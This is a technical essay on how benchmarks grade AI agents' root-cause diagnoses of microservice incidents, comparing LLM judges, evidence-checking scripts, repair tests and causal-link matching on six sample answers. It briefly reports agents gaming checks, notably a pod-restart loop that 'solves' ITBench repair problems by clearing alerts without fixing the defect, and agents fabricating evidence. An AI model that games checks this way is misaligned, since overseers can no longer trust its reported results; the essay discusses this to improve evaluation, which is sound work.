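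The separation also makes the judge's precise threshold for detail less important, but the judge still has to decide when a mechanism is specific enough to count as exact. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it scores causal agreement, not similarity of wording. They had two experts grade a sample without seeing the judge's scores, and they revised the rubric based on systematic errors. They don't publish how often the judge and the experts agreed, so there is less evidence for this judge's accuracy than for SREGym's.

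### Which rules remove anchoring and which build it in

A grading rule fails a useful test if a judge could apply it just by comparing the two texts, without considering what an engineer would do differently. RefMatch's instruction fails completely. Several rules in the more careful rubrics also fail, though each has an understandable purpose. The table lists a suggested replacement for each of them, tied to the fault and its repair.

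| Rule | What can go wrong in Scenario 1 | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage content beyond the reference (RefEval) | An agent loses credit for giving the flag's name and old value | Ignore extra detail unless it is false or would change the repair |
| Half credit if a key detail is missing (ITBench) | The score depends on whether the record's author wrote down the flag's name | Half credit if an engineer could not tell which setting to change back |
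| Recall over every recorded root cause (ITBench) | An agent that names only the flag gets a third of the recall | Full recall for the earliest cause that an engineer has to change |
| Include every component in the record (SREGym) | An agent loses a point for skipping the rollout | Include the origin and the place where users felt the failure |

The replacements require the benchmark's author to decide what the repair is and write it down. For Scenario 1, the author needs only one sentence saying that the engineer must return the traffic setting in flagd-config to its normal value. For a metastable failure with two interacting causes, the author would have to state which changes restore the system and which stop the failure from coming back. This is more work than describing the fault, but the author already knows what the injection script changed and can test the repair on the cluster.

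Other rules in these rubrics already reduce anchoring. ITBench's aliases let an agent use a different name, SLS-Bench allows extra detail, so precise answers aren't penalized, and Diviner gives no credit for restating the alert's symptoms. SREGym's question about knock-on failures makes the judge consider causal order, which is the only thing wrong with D. That question may deserve more than one point in nine. A simple change would be to fail any diagnosis that reverses the origin and its effects, whatever its total score.

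One drawback of rules about repairs is that they give the judge more freedom. "Is this component in the answer?" has a fairly clear answer, while "could an engineer act on this?" requires judgment, and two models may judge differently. This is one reason to keep a checklist instead of asking for a single overall impression. But consistency is of little use if both models depart from the expert on the same cases, as the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 shows. The designer can also reduce the freedom by listing, for each incident, a few changes that would have prevented it and a few that wouldn't, and asking the judge whether the agent's explanation implies that the same changes would have worked.

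Better rules work only if the judge follows them, and GPT-5.2 kept penalizing harmless detail after the researchers rewrote its prompt. Better rules also can't compensate for a false fault record.

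## Grading without the fault record

A tester who worries that the fault record will anchor the grader can leave it out of the prompt. The grader then has to compare the explanation with something else, such as the agent's own investigation, the telemetry or the running system. These sources have no preferred wording, which should benefit answer B, but they don't directly establish which fault the tester injected.

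The difference is easier to see with F, a sixth test answer for Scenario 1 that is fluent but wrong: "A promotion brought a rush of shoppers to the site. Requests to frontend-proxy climbed far above normal, the proxy ran out of capacity, and visitors saw slow pages and errors." Only the second sentence is true. The extra shoppers came from the load generator after somebody raised its setting. An engineer who believed F would add copies of the proxy and wait for the promotion to end.

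### Judging the reasoning

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo gave six open models the alerts from simulated incidents and access to a map of how the system's components connect. Each model returned three ranked guesses at the cause, with a path from cause to symptom and a written justification. The researchers also kept each model's trace, a log of what it wrote, which tools it called and what they returned.

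They read 30 outputs, drew up a list of reasoning failures, and revised it over seven rounds, using 20 new outputs in each. The final list has 16 entries.

| Group | Reasoning failures |
|---|---|
| Procedural | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating imagined tool output as real; excessive speculation; repetition without progress; arithmetic errors |
| Specific to root cause analysis | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reported a symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
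| General | Fabricated evidence; a cause that comes after its effect; unsupported causal links; insufficient evidence; settling on one hypothesis too early; logical fallacies; contradictions |

The judge, GPT-5, receives these definitions, the trace and the final answer. For each guess, it first searches the alerts up to three times for every piece of evidence the model cited. If the evidence exists, the judge checks how the model interpreted the metrics, whether the timestamps fit the claimed order and whether the map supports the causal links. It then reads the whole trace for failures such as ignoring a contradictory result. For each failure, it must quote the relevant passage and rate the severity from 1 to 5.

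GPT-5 annotated 3,073 traces in this way. To check its reliability, two of the researchers independently reviewed 30 of them, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. The agreement is very high, but the sample is small, and GPT-5 had already annotated the traces. If the reviewers could see its labels, those labels may have anchored their judgments.

This judge isn't fully reference-free either, because its prompt includes the true location and type of the fault as "context only". The judge is instructed not to mark a failure just because the model disagrees with that context, but a judge that knows an answer is wrong may still look harder for flaws in the reasoning. A tester can delete the fault details from the prompt, but would then need to measure the agreement again.

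Hindsight could also have inflated the link that Riddell and colleagues found between bad reasoning and wrong answers. The chance of a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points lower with each of four failures: settling on one hypothesis too early, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update a belief. *Beyond Fault Localization* offers stronger evidence that such failures do harm, because its researchers intervened by adding safeguards against common failures in handling evidence. The agents' accuracy at naming the faulty service rose in every configuration they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

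Better reasoning therefore makes a correct diagnosis more likely, but an explanation can be coherent and still be wrong. In the Waterloo study, Llama 3.3 70B, working step by step on an online shop, gave a first guess whose path existed on the system map in 54% of cases, but it named the right component and type of fault in only 0.3%. A valid path is only one part of sound reasoning. More fundamentally, the evidence an agent has seen may fit several causes, and F's reasoning from high traffic to an overloaded proxy is sound.

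The judge's instructions also allow plausible speculation that fits the alerts and the map, so the invented promotion wouldn't necessarily count as an unsupported causal link. The check for insufficient evidence might catch it, because a high request count could come from either a promotion or a raised flag. But traces with insufficient evidence were more likely to contain a correct guess than traces without that failure. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement for three guesses, which led models to pad a good first guess with weak alternatives. A grader that rejected every trace with insufficient evidence would discard many correct answers.

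A rule of "no failures" would be stricter still, since the average trace contained about five failures. Some of the criteria also penalize a short route to the right answer. For example, the judge must mark a model for settling too early if it considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives. An agent that opened flagd-config first, saw the change and stopped looking would meet this criterion, though an experienced engineer might do the same.

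The support an agent gives for its diagnosis can also weaken without a similar drop in how closely the diagnosis matches the reference. In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each diagnosis an outcome score, based on an engineer's account of the incident, and a process score, based on its use of evidence, alternatives and contradictions. When they removed the part of their system that ties findings to evidence, the process score on ten incidents fell from 53.8 to 35.4, while the outcome score fell from 53.6 to 49.1. The process score rates a record that the system exports, so the removal itself was bound to cause some of that score's drop.

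Judging the process has one clear advantage when the evidence is inconclusive. In one of Bi and colleagues' incidents, a surge of connections coincided with storage trouble. A simpler version of their system confidently identified the disks as the cause. The full system rated the surge as more likely but left the cause open and named the check that would settle it. A judge grading the reasoning can give credit for leaving the cause open, while one with the fault record will mostly look for the recorded cause.

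### Checking claims against the data

A script can check whether evidence exists without relying on a language model's reading of a long trace. *C-RE-ACT* (Salvat Lozano, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that writes incident reports about a mobile network. In 280 runs, the researchers deliberately dropped or delayed packets on one of four interfaces between parts of the network. They argue that comparing the reports with a reference wouldn't show whether the cited evidence existed, so their script tests every checkable claim against a causal graph of the incident and a ranking of suspicious metrics.

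One of the agent's tools learns the graph from 40 metrics recorded before and during the incident. It adds a node for the incident, and an arrow from this node to a metric means that the incident seems to affect that metric directly. The tool's input includes the time of the incident but not the fault the researchers injected.

| Claim in the report | Claims or reports that passed |
|---|---|
| The metric exists | 645 of 650 claims |
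| The quoted rank or score is right | 565 of 565 claims |
| The incident affects the metric directly | 534 of 616 claims |
| The metric in the failure chain is reachable from the incident | 360 of 366 claims |
| The list of affected interfaces matches the graph | 262 of 280 reports |
| The list of affected components matches the graph | 209 of 280 reports |

178 reports (64%) passed every check, and 226 (81%) passed all the checks on metrics. The agent almost never invented evidence. Many of the errors about components came from a second tool that answers the agent's questions about the graph. Of the 62 reports that missed an affected component, 56 followed a wrong answer from that tool.

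The agent named the correct interface in 269 of the 280 incidents, so at least 91 reports located the fault correctly and still failed a check. These pass rates therefore don't measure how often the diagnosis was right. If a benchmark required a report to pass every check, a report that located the fault correctly would fail for listing the affected components incompletely, though most engineers would forgive that omission.

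The opposite error is also possible because the graph can be wrong. One of the interfaces carries only about one packet per second, so the weaker attacks on it dropped 7 to 23 packets. In three incidents on that interface, the graph connected the incident only to metrics from other interfaces. A report that described such a graph faithfully would pass every check and direct the engineer to the wrong interface. Graphs from repeats of the same attack also shared a median of only half their arrows. Salvat Lozano and colleagues advise reading the arrows between metrics as plausible paths, not established causal links.

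Even a perfect graph of the metrics wouldn't expose F. The rise in requests, the overloaded proxy and the errors are all in the telemetry, but no metric records promotions, so a script can't check F's claim about one. Answer D would also pass the failure-chain test, which requires each metric to be reachable from the incident but doesn't check their order in the report. A script could compare each step with the direction of the graph's arrows, which would catch D, but the arrows are so unstable that it would sometimes fail A too.

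Vague answers also do well when a grader checks only the specifics they contain. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) describe a script for questions about program code that requires every identifier, file path and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool. They score correctness separately, since an agent can give the right answer from memory. An answer with none of these details passes the script automatically, so E would pass.

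B would pass for the same reason, since "the gateway at the shop's entrance" isn't an identifier. If the script required recognised names instead, both E and B would fail, so wording would again affect the grade, even without a fault record. This already happens on a small scale in C-RE-ACT, where the five metric names that failed the first check were shortened forms of real ones. A language model can handle such variations better, as Diviner's groundedness judge presumably does, but it can't find evidence about a promotion in telemetry that contains none.

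### Testing the repair

A benchmark can test the agent's actions instead of reading its explanation. *Executable Ground Truth* (C and Yashwanth) presents TraceRoot, in which an agent investigates logs and edits the faulty source file. A program then runs the failing scenario from end to end to verify the patch. No judge compares wording, so an agent that thinks in B's terms is at no disadvantage. Three models with reasoning enabled fixed all five incidents, while three without it fixed one each, mainly because they never finished. Five incidents are too few to rank the models, but a grader that only reads reports would have missed why the weaker ones failed.

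SREGym tests repairs on a live system. The agent submits a diagnosis, then tries to fix the problem without being told whether the diagnosis was right. A program written for that problem then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, using measures such as the share of customer requests that succeed. A judge with the fault record grades the diagnosis separately, so the results show how often an agent fixes a problem it apparently misunderstood. The last column below is calculated from Clark and colleagues' figures for runs without added disturbances. Stratus is an agent built for this kind of work.

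| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 30% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 32% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 16% |

With disturbances, the figures in the last column rise to between 26% and 36%. A successful repair is therefore decent evidence of a correct diagnosis, but far from proof. Clark and colleagues describe two ways agents repaired systems after a wrong diagnosis. Some matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to work. Others noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. An agent that corrected itself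 may well have understood the fault by the end, rather than succeeding by luck.

The published figures can't rule out a third possibility, that some of these diagnoses were correct and the judge rejected them for their wording or level of detail. Runs with a failed diagnosis and a successful repair would be a good place for a benchmark designer to look for answers like B.

Repair tests can also fail a correct diagnosis. Between 11% and 32% of the correct diagnoses in the table were followed by a failed repair. An agent can know what is wrong and still write a bad command, so a tester grading explanations shouldn't count these cases as failures.

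How much a successful repair reveals also depends on what the program checks. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts pods can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, because it clears the alert without fixing the defect. In Scenario 1, adding copies of frontend-proxy might clear the alert even while the load generator kept flooding the shop. Switching off the load generator would also clear it, because the shop would then have no customers.

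SREGym's requirement that the fault be gone would block both tricks, but whoever writes the program that checks this has to know what the fault was. The grader still contains the tester's knowledge, as code instead of prose. Code can also be too narrow. If it checked only whether the traffic flag had returned to its old value, an agent that repaired the shop by lowering the number of simulated shoppers through another setting would fail the test. A better program would measure the traffic itself.

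### Judges that write their own reference

Judges tend to be lenient when they have nothing to compare an answer with. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge answers to difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU Pro. The share of answers the models marked correct exceeded the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points. The physics judges in the blind condition also gave full marks to some wrong but reasonable-looking numbers.

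Lin and colleagues propose having the judge answer the question first. The judge's answer then goes into the grading prompt as the reference, and the judge compares the other model's answer with it. On MMLU Pro, this worked better than ordinary judging when the judge could answer more than half of the questions itself. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other tests.

The method ties the judge's verdicts closely to its own knowledge. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and correctly judging another model's answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was right. On MMLU Pro, the method raised this correlation from 0.13–0.29 to 0.41–0.59, depending on the judge. This helps on questions the judge can answer, but the researchers acknowledge that on others the judge may penalize a correct answer for differing from its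 own wrong one.

This method is a poor fit for incidents, at least the hard ones. On 13 SREGym problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, agents that could investigate a live system gave correct diagnoses in 15% to 51% of runs. A judge that has only a saved log would probably do worse.

A judge without the fault record is also likely to make the same mistakes as the agents it grades. In SREGym's failing-disk problem, the agents blamed the application's error handling. A judge built on a similar model would probably do the same and use that diagnosis as its reference. It would then pass the agents that shared its mistake and fail any agent that correctly blamed the disk. A false fault record also leads to wrong grades, but a tester can find the error and correct it once for every agent. A reference the judge writes itself may change from one run to the next, and it can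 sound confident even when it is wrong.

### The test answers without the record

The table below works through Scenario 1 under each method. It assumes that every agent kept an honest log, including the time of the flag change if it found one, and made the repair its explanation suggests. The agents behind A and B reset the flag, those behind C and E revert all recent configuration changes, and those behind D and F enlarge the proxy. The last column assumes that the judge concluded the promotion was the cause and wrote something like F as its reference.

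| Answer | Judge of reasoning | Script that checks evidence | Repair clears the alert | Repair removes the fault | Self-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B | Pass | Depends on how it treats names | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| E | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| F | Probably pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

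The judge of reasoning and both repair tests accept B, the answer that a judge anchored on the record is most likely to reject. The judge of reasoning can also reject D without the record, since the log shows that the flag changed before the proxy was overloaded. But even E passes both repair tests, and C now passes almost every check, whatever level of detail the task required, because a vague cause can rest on sound evidence and lead to a successful rollback.

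F is the most worrying case. A judge with an accurate fault record would almost certainly fail it, because the record attributes the traffic to a configuration change. Without the record, only the test for the fault itself reliably rejects F. If the judge writes its own reference and it is a bad one, F is the only answer that passes.

On a live cluster, a tester could expose F by asking the agent, before the repair, what would happen to the traffic if somebody reset the flag. F implies that the shoppers would keep coming, but the tester could then reset the flag and watch the traffic fall. This tests the explanation directly, however the agent worded it. The tester still has to know which flag to reset, so the grader needs at least that much of the fault record.

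## Matching claims and causal links one by one

Claim-matching grading also uses the fault record, but the judge compares the answer with it one statement at a time, so it doesn't have to judge the two texts as a whole. The agent's developers can then see which statement was wrong. The result still depends on what the record's author chose to include.

### From whole answers to single claims

For Scenario 1, the grader works in four steps:

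1. Split the answer and the record into single claims, such as "frontend-proxy was overloaded".
2. Map the answer's names to the record's components, so that "the gateway at the shop's entrance" becomes frontend-proxy.
3. Test the claims for entailment. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.
4. Compute precision, the share of the answer's claims that the record supports, and recall, the share of the record's claims that the answer covers. F1 combines the two, as it does for ITBench's lists of components.

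Entailment has a direction. "Someone set the flag to 50" entails "someone set the flag", but not the other way round. The judge therefore measures precision by checking whether each claim in the answer follows from the record, and recall by checking whether each claim in the record follows from the answer.

The best-known version of this method is *FActScore* (2023), which scores long texts written by language models. It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against a knowledge source:

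score = supported facts / all facts in the text

This measures precision without recall, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts, as acknowledged in the paper. Answer E makes only one claim, that there was a configuration problem. That claim follows from the record for Scenario 1, as it would from the record of any configuration fault, so E's precision is perfect. Its recall is zero because nothing specific in the record follows from the claim. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures both precision and recall, and also describes a form of recall that gives important facts more weight.

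Weighting claims by importance matters because FActScore counts every fact equally, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists as one of its three basic assumptions. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared ordinary answers with versions that left out the key information or got it wrong. FActScore hardly changed when the key information was missing and fell by only about 5–7% when it was wrong. A precision score focused on vital claims fell by about 25% on questions with a single answer.

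The cause of an incident is this kind of key information. An agent that names a wrong cause but makes nine correct statements about the symptoms gets a precision of 0.9.

### How well models split and compare claims

Language models are good at splitting ordinary factual text into separate claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated its source, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. But the answers were about people, science and geography, and an incident explanation depends more on how its statements connect.

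Splitting can destroy those connections. *TriQua* (2026) warns that strictly atomic facts often lose essential context. For example, "The new setting made the pods generate a large number of requests" could become "the pods generated requests", which is also true when the shop is running normally. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the number of pieces also affects the score. Suppose a record contains the rollout and four other claims. An agent that omits only the rollout loses 1/5 of the recall if the splitter counts the rollout as one claim, but 3/7 if it splits the rollout into three.

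A splitter can also change what a claim means. DecMetrics describes how a splitter could turn a wrong birth date into the right one, giving the text credit for a fact it got wrong. Similarly, a model that knows how load generators work might put answer D's events in their usual order while splitting them, removing D's only error before the judge sees it.

If a claim is split too little, a judge may accept all of it when the evidence supports only some of its parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) repeatedly found this mistake in its error analysis. Asking the model to correct its own splits may not help, because according to *CREDENCE* (2026) this can create new compound claims while removing old ones.

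The entailment judge adds its own errors, some of which look like reference anchoring. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tests how many facts language models can state about a subject, and its judge labels each fact as entailed, contradicted or neutral. Of the judge's explanations for marking a reference fact as not covered, 7% cited the model's failure to state the fact "explicitly". The researchers conclude that the judge sometimes requires a nearly word-for-word restatement. When they submitted the reference facts as a model's answer, measured recall was 92.9% instead of the correct 100%.

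If 7% of claims are missed, and misses are independent and equally common for incidents, all four links in a perfect answer to Scenario 1 would be recognised only 74% of the time. A pass mark that required full recall would fail about a quarter of perfect answers.

Splitting only the answer or only the reference takes less compute than splitting both, but the choice affects accuracy. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that split the answer, the reference, both or neither. On ASQA, a set of questions whose answers have to cover several points, judges that split the reference were 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than judges using an equally detailed rubric for the whole answer, though they used 28–29% more tokens. Judges that split only the answer were less accurate than those using the rubric. On common misconceptions,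 where the main problem is a false statement, splitting the answer worked about as well as the rubric or better.

The ranking also depended on how strict the labels were. On 60 examples that one researcher had labelled by a looser standard of completeness, splitting the answer did slightly better. Most incident benchmarks need to check both whether an agent left out the cause and whether it invented one. These results suggest splitting the record for the first check and the answer for the second.

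### From claims to causal links

If the claims are single events, even perfect splitting and entailment judgments would not catch answer D. D mentions all the main events in the record and no others, so its precision and recall over them are both 1.

The grader therefore has to compare causal links, each with a cause, an effect and an arrow from one to the other. The record for Scenario 1 has these four:

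flagd-config → load-generator deployment → load-generator pod → load-generator service → frontend-proxy

Answer C blames a configuration change that caused a traffic surge, which overloaded the edge proxy. Suppose the grader maps the configuration change to flagd-config, the traffic surge to the load-generator service (which received the high volume of requests) and the edge proxy to frontend-proxy. C then has two links:

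- flagd-config → load-generator service
- load-generator service → frontend-proxy

Only the second of C's two links is in the record. The record has four links, so under strict matching C has a recall of 1/4, a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.33.

But C's first link is correct, because it follows from the record's first three links taken together. A grader that compares links in pairs misses this. The solution is to count a link as supported if the record contains any directed path from its cause to its effect. A path runs from flagd-config through the deployment and the pod to the service, so both of C's links are now supported.

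This change does not raise D's score. Its first link runs from frontend-proxy to the load-generator service, but no arrow in the record leaves frontend-proxy. Its other three links also run against the arrows. The table compares the methods on all six test answers, including F, which blames a sales promotion for the traffic. The results assume that the grader maps every name correctly and treats F's rush of requests as the volume at the load-generator service.

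| Answer | F1 over components | Links in the answer | Links that match exactly | Links supported by a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1.00 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1.00 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strict matching doesn't distinguish C from F, because each has two links, one of which matches, although only C is true. Path matching does distinguish them, because nothing in the record leads from a promotion to the surge.

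B's score depends on the mapping of names. If the grader doesn't recognise "the traffic simulator" as the load-generator deployment, B loses the links into and out of that deployment, which make up half of its score. Anchoring on wording can therefore still occur in the second step of the procedure, but it is easier to find there because a tester can print the mapping and check it.

The mapping can also be too generous. C never mentions the feature-flag settings, but the grader filled them in from the record because only one configuration change listed there raises traffic. If an engineer has to edit a single setting, the grader should separately require the answer to identify that setting, and C would fail that requirement.

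### Where path matching goes wrong

Path matching makes recall harder to define. The simplest rule counts a link in the record as covered if it lies on a path between the two ends of a link in the answer. Under that rule, an answer with the single link "the change to flagd-config overloaded frontend-proxy" gets full precision and full recall. That is reasonable if the agent only has to find what to revert. If it also has to explain how the change caused the overload, the grader needs a list of intermediate steps that an answer must include.

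The method also assumes that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, which isn't always true. Suppose a surge in traffic makes an autoscaler add copies of a service, and the extra copies keep the service healthy. Both links are true, but the surge didn't keep the service healthy. This should rarely matter for a record that contains only harmful effects.

Loops are a bigger problem. In SREGym's retry storm, overload leads to retries, which lead to more overload. A graph of this failure has a path in both directions, so path matching accepts the two events in either order. The grader can avoid this by treating the first and later overloads as separate events, but only if the record includes times.

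Agents may also draw arrows backwards while describing the cause correctly. Jha and colleagues give an example from the ITBench incident involving the email service. In its file, the agent lists the checkout service as the source of a link and the email service as its target, but in the link's text it attributes errors in the checkout service to the email service. The arrow follows the request from caller to called service, but the errors spread the other way. A program that compares only the arrows would treat this agent like D. The task should specify that arrows run from cause to effect, and the judge should also read the text.

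### Partial credit for being close

ITBench's original grader, from 2025, gave partial credit in a different way. Jha and colleagues wanted to distinguish an agent that blamed a component next to the faulty one from an agent that was nowhere near. Their Normalized Topology-Aware Match, or NTAM, uses a map of the system in which each component is a point and each line is a relationship, such as a deployment owning a set of pods. The score combines three things:

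- Distance: a component that the agent names earns more the closer it is to a correct one on the map. The type of relationship matters, and components with fewer connections earn more because they narrow the search further.
- Position: getting the root cause right is worth more than getting a later component in the chain.
- Length: naming too many or too few components lowers the score.

The result lies between 0 and 1. GPT-4o named the exact root cause in 13.8% of runs but averaged 0.39 on NTAM for the root cause and 0.34 for the chain. Llama 3.3 70B named the exact root cause in 3.1% of runs and averaged 0.16 for both the root cause and the chain. So the agents' wrong answers were sometimes close to the right one, which exact matching would not show.

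NTAM needs no language model, and the wording of a causal story doesn't affect its scores. But it compares sets of components, so the direction of the links doesn't affect them either. D names every component in the chain, so its chain score would be perfect. Its root-cause score would be lower if it marked only the proxy as the cause.

Closeness on a map is also a rough guide to causation. *CTBench* (2026), a benchmark for faults in telecom networks, supplements exact matching with a similar score. An agent that blames a healthy device one hop from the faulty one, with the same role and at the same site, gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53. A technician following this answer would at least visit the right site, but might replace a working device.

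### When one missing cause means zero

ITBench-AA gives a list of components a score of zero if it misses any of the recorded root causes, with no partial credit for closeness. If the list includes them all, its score is its precision. Artificial Analysis and IBM average the scores over three runs of each of 59 incidents.

Under this rule, it matters a great deal which causes are recorded. The table shows the rule applied to Scenario 1 with two possible records. The first contains only the earliest cause, and the second contains the three causes marked in ITBench's 2026 record.

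| Components the agent lists | Record: flagd-config | Record: flagd-config, deployment and pod |
|---|---|---|
| flagd-config | 1 | 0 |
| flagd-config, deployment and pod | 0.33 | 1 |
| frontend-proxy | 0 | 0 |

The same correct answer can get full marks or none. ITBench-AA reduces this problem by asking the agent for the smallest set of independent root causes, which specifies the kind of list expected and points to the first record.

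The rule also penalizes some true statements. Artificial Analysis and IBM report that models that investigate for longer tend to add symptoms or "upstream fault-injection mechanisms", such as the controller of Chaos Mesh, a tool for breaking systems on purpose. These count as false positives, even though the controller caused the incident and switching it off would have prevented it. Leaving the controller out makes sense because a real outage doesn't have one, but an agent on a test cluster can't be expected to guess this. The task should tell agents to ignore the testing tools.

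### Right service, unsupported path

Two studies from 2026 checked whether agents that found the right service also understood how the fault had spread. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 500 incidents with a record of every step from fault to symptom. Their labelling protocol, PAVE, uses what they call forward verification, which traces the effects of the known injected fault towards the symptom, whereas an agent must reason backwards from the symptom.

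They tested 11 models with three criteria of different strictness:

| Criterion | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent named exactly the right set of root causes | 20.7% |
| It named at least one correct service | 76.0% |
| It also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% |

The difference between the last two rows means that in about one in five cases where the agent identified the correct service, it had no verified explanation of how that service caused the symptom. Fang and colleagues call these ungrounded diagnoses. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) uses the term "keyword luck" for what can produce them. That benchmark includes 400 incidents on which agents also earn credit for the key evidence their reasoning covers.

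The second study, *Beyond Fault Localization*, analysed 5,000 runs, with 500 incidents for each of ten combinations of agent and model. At the end of every run, the agent reported a root cause and a graph of how the fault had spread between services. The researchers compared this graph with one they had checked, using exact matching to calculate one F1 score for the services and another for the directed links. The table gives some of their results, with both F1 scores based only on runs that found the right root cause.

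| Agent and model | Correct root cause | F1 over services | F1 over links |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

No combination scored higher than 0.67 on links, even in these successful runs. Changing the model from Qwen to Sonnet raised ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy by almost 11 percentage points but barely changed its link score. The researchers conclude that agents find it harder to work out how a fault spreads than to notice which services are behaving abnormally.

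They are probably right, but exact matching exaggerates the difference. If an agent skips one service in the middle of a five-service chain and gets everything else right, it names four of the five services, for an F1 of 0.89. Only two of the three links it reports match, for an F1 of 0.57. That gap is bigger than the one in Sonnet's row, even though this agent has made no causal mistake. A path-based score for the same 5,000 graphs would show how much of the gap comes from harmless omissions.

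Some of the gap comes from real mistakes about direction. The researchers read all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's failed runs and found that the agent had misread which side of a call the telemetry described in 86.0% of Sonnet's failures and 61.5% of Qwen's. This mistake reverses the fault's direction between the caller and the service it calls. Errors like D's are therefore common among wrong diagnoses, and a grader that ignores arrows would miss an important part of what went wrong.

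The two studies share most of their researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence. They also use different measures. The verified path in OpenRCA 2.0 is closer to path matching and makes the agents look somewhat better. The card for *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1*, a related collection of 635 incidents, lists both an F1 score for the causal graph and a measure of path reachability. Reporting both measures seems sensible.

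### The cost of recording every link

Clark and colleagues rejected this approach for SREGym. They argue that annotating how a failure spreads is laborious, error-prone and hard to scale, so they used a short description of the root cause with a checklist instead. SREGym has 90 finished problems, but its tools can combine faults and components in 3,623 workable ways, not counting added disturbances or a second fault. Writing one sentence for each combination is feasible, but drawing and checking a graph for each would take much more work.

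*Beyond Fault Localization* describes the work involved in making these graphs. For each of the 500 incidents, one annotator used software to produce a graph from telemetry recorded before and after the injection and a map of which services call one another. Two reviewers then each accepted or rejected it, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the graphs, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.59. Kappa is low because both accepted nearly every graph and so would have agreed on about 94% by chance. The published percentages imply that one reviewer rejected 16 graphs and the other 17, with 10 in common.

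These figures suggest that gross errors are rare. They are weaker evidence that another engineer would have drawn the same graph, because both reviewers only had to decide whether a finished graph was acceptable. A reviewer can easily approve a plausible graph that is missing a link. Measuring agreement between engineers would require having two people graph the same incidents separately and comparing their links.

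Automation can reduce the work of building reference chains in some settings. *DataTrace* (2026), which covers faults in data systems, derives its chains automatically from lineage, the stored history of which data came from which. Microservices have no equally complete history. Request traces show which service called which, but a full disk or an overloaded machine can spread a fault between services that never call each other. Learning the causal graph from metrics isn't reliable enough either. In C-RE-ACT, the graphs shared only about half their arrows when the same attack was repeated.

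Clark and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for a large benchmark that only needs pass-or-fail grades. A smaller set of carefully drawn graphs is still worth the effort because it can show developers which step of the explanation their agents get wrong.

### The record still determines which claims count

Suppose an agent gives all four links of Scenario 1 and adds the flag's name, its old value and the minute somebody changed it. All three additions are true, but none is in the record. If the grader counts them as unsupported, they lower precision from 1 to 4/7 and F1 from 1 to 0.73.

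A grader can avoid this by treating claims the reference omits differently from claims it contradicts. In *Beyond Questions*, most of the facts the judge did not accept were neutral, meaning the reference neither supported nor contradicted them. The researchers attribute the neutral verdicts to limitations of the benchmark and the contradictions to real errors by the models. An incident grader could deduct only for contradicted claims and check neutral ones against the telemetry. The claim about the flag's old value would then not lose points merely because the reference omits it. F's promotion would probably still lose points as a contradiction, because the record gives a different origin for the same traffic.

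Path matching has a similar problem with extra detail. It helps answers that skip a component in the record, but not answers that add one. The service flagd reads flagd-config and passes the settings on, so an agent could correctly report flagd-config → flagd → load-generator deployment. The record links flagd-config directly to the deployment, so neither of the agent's links matches. To fix this, the grader should also let a link in the record match a path in the answer. It then has to check the extra component against the telemetry, or an agent could insert invented steps without losing credit.

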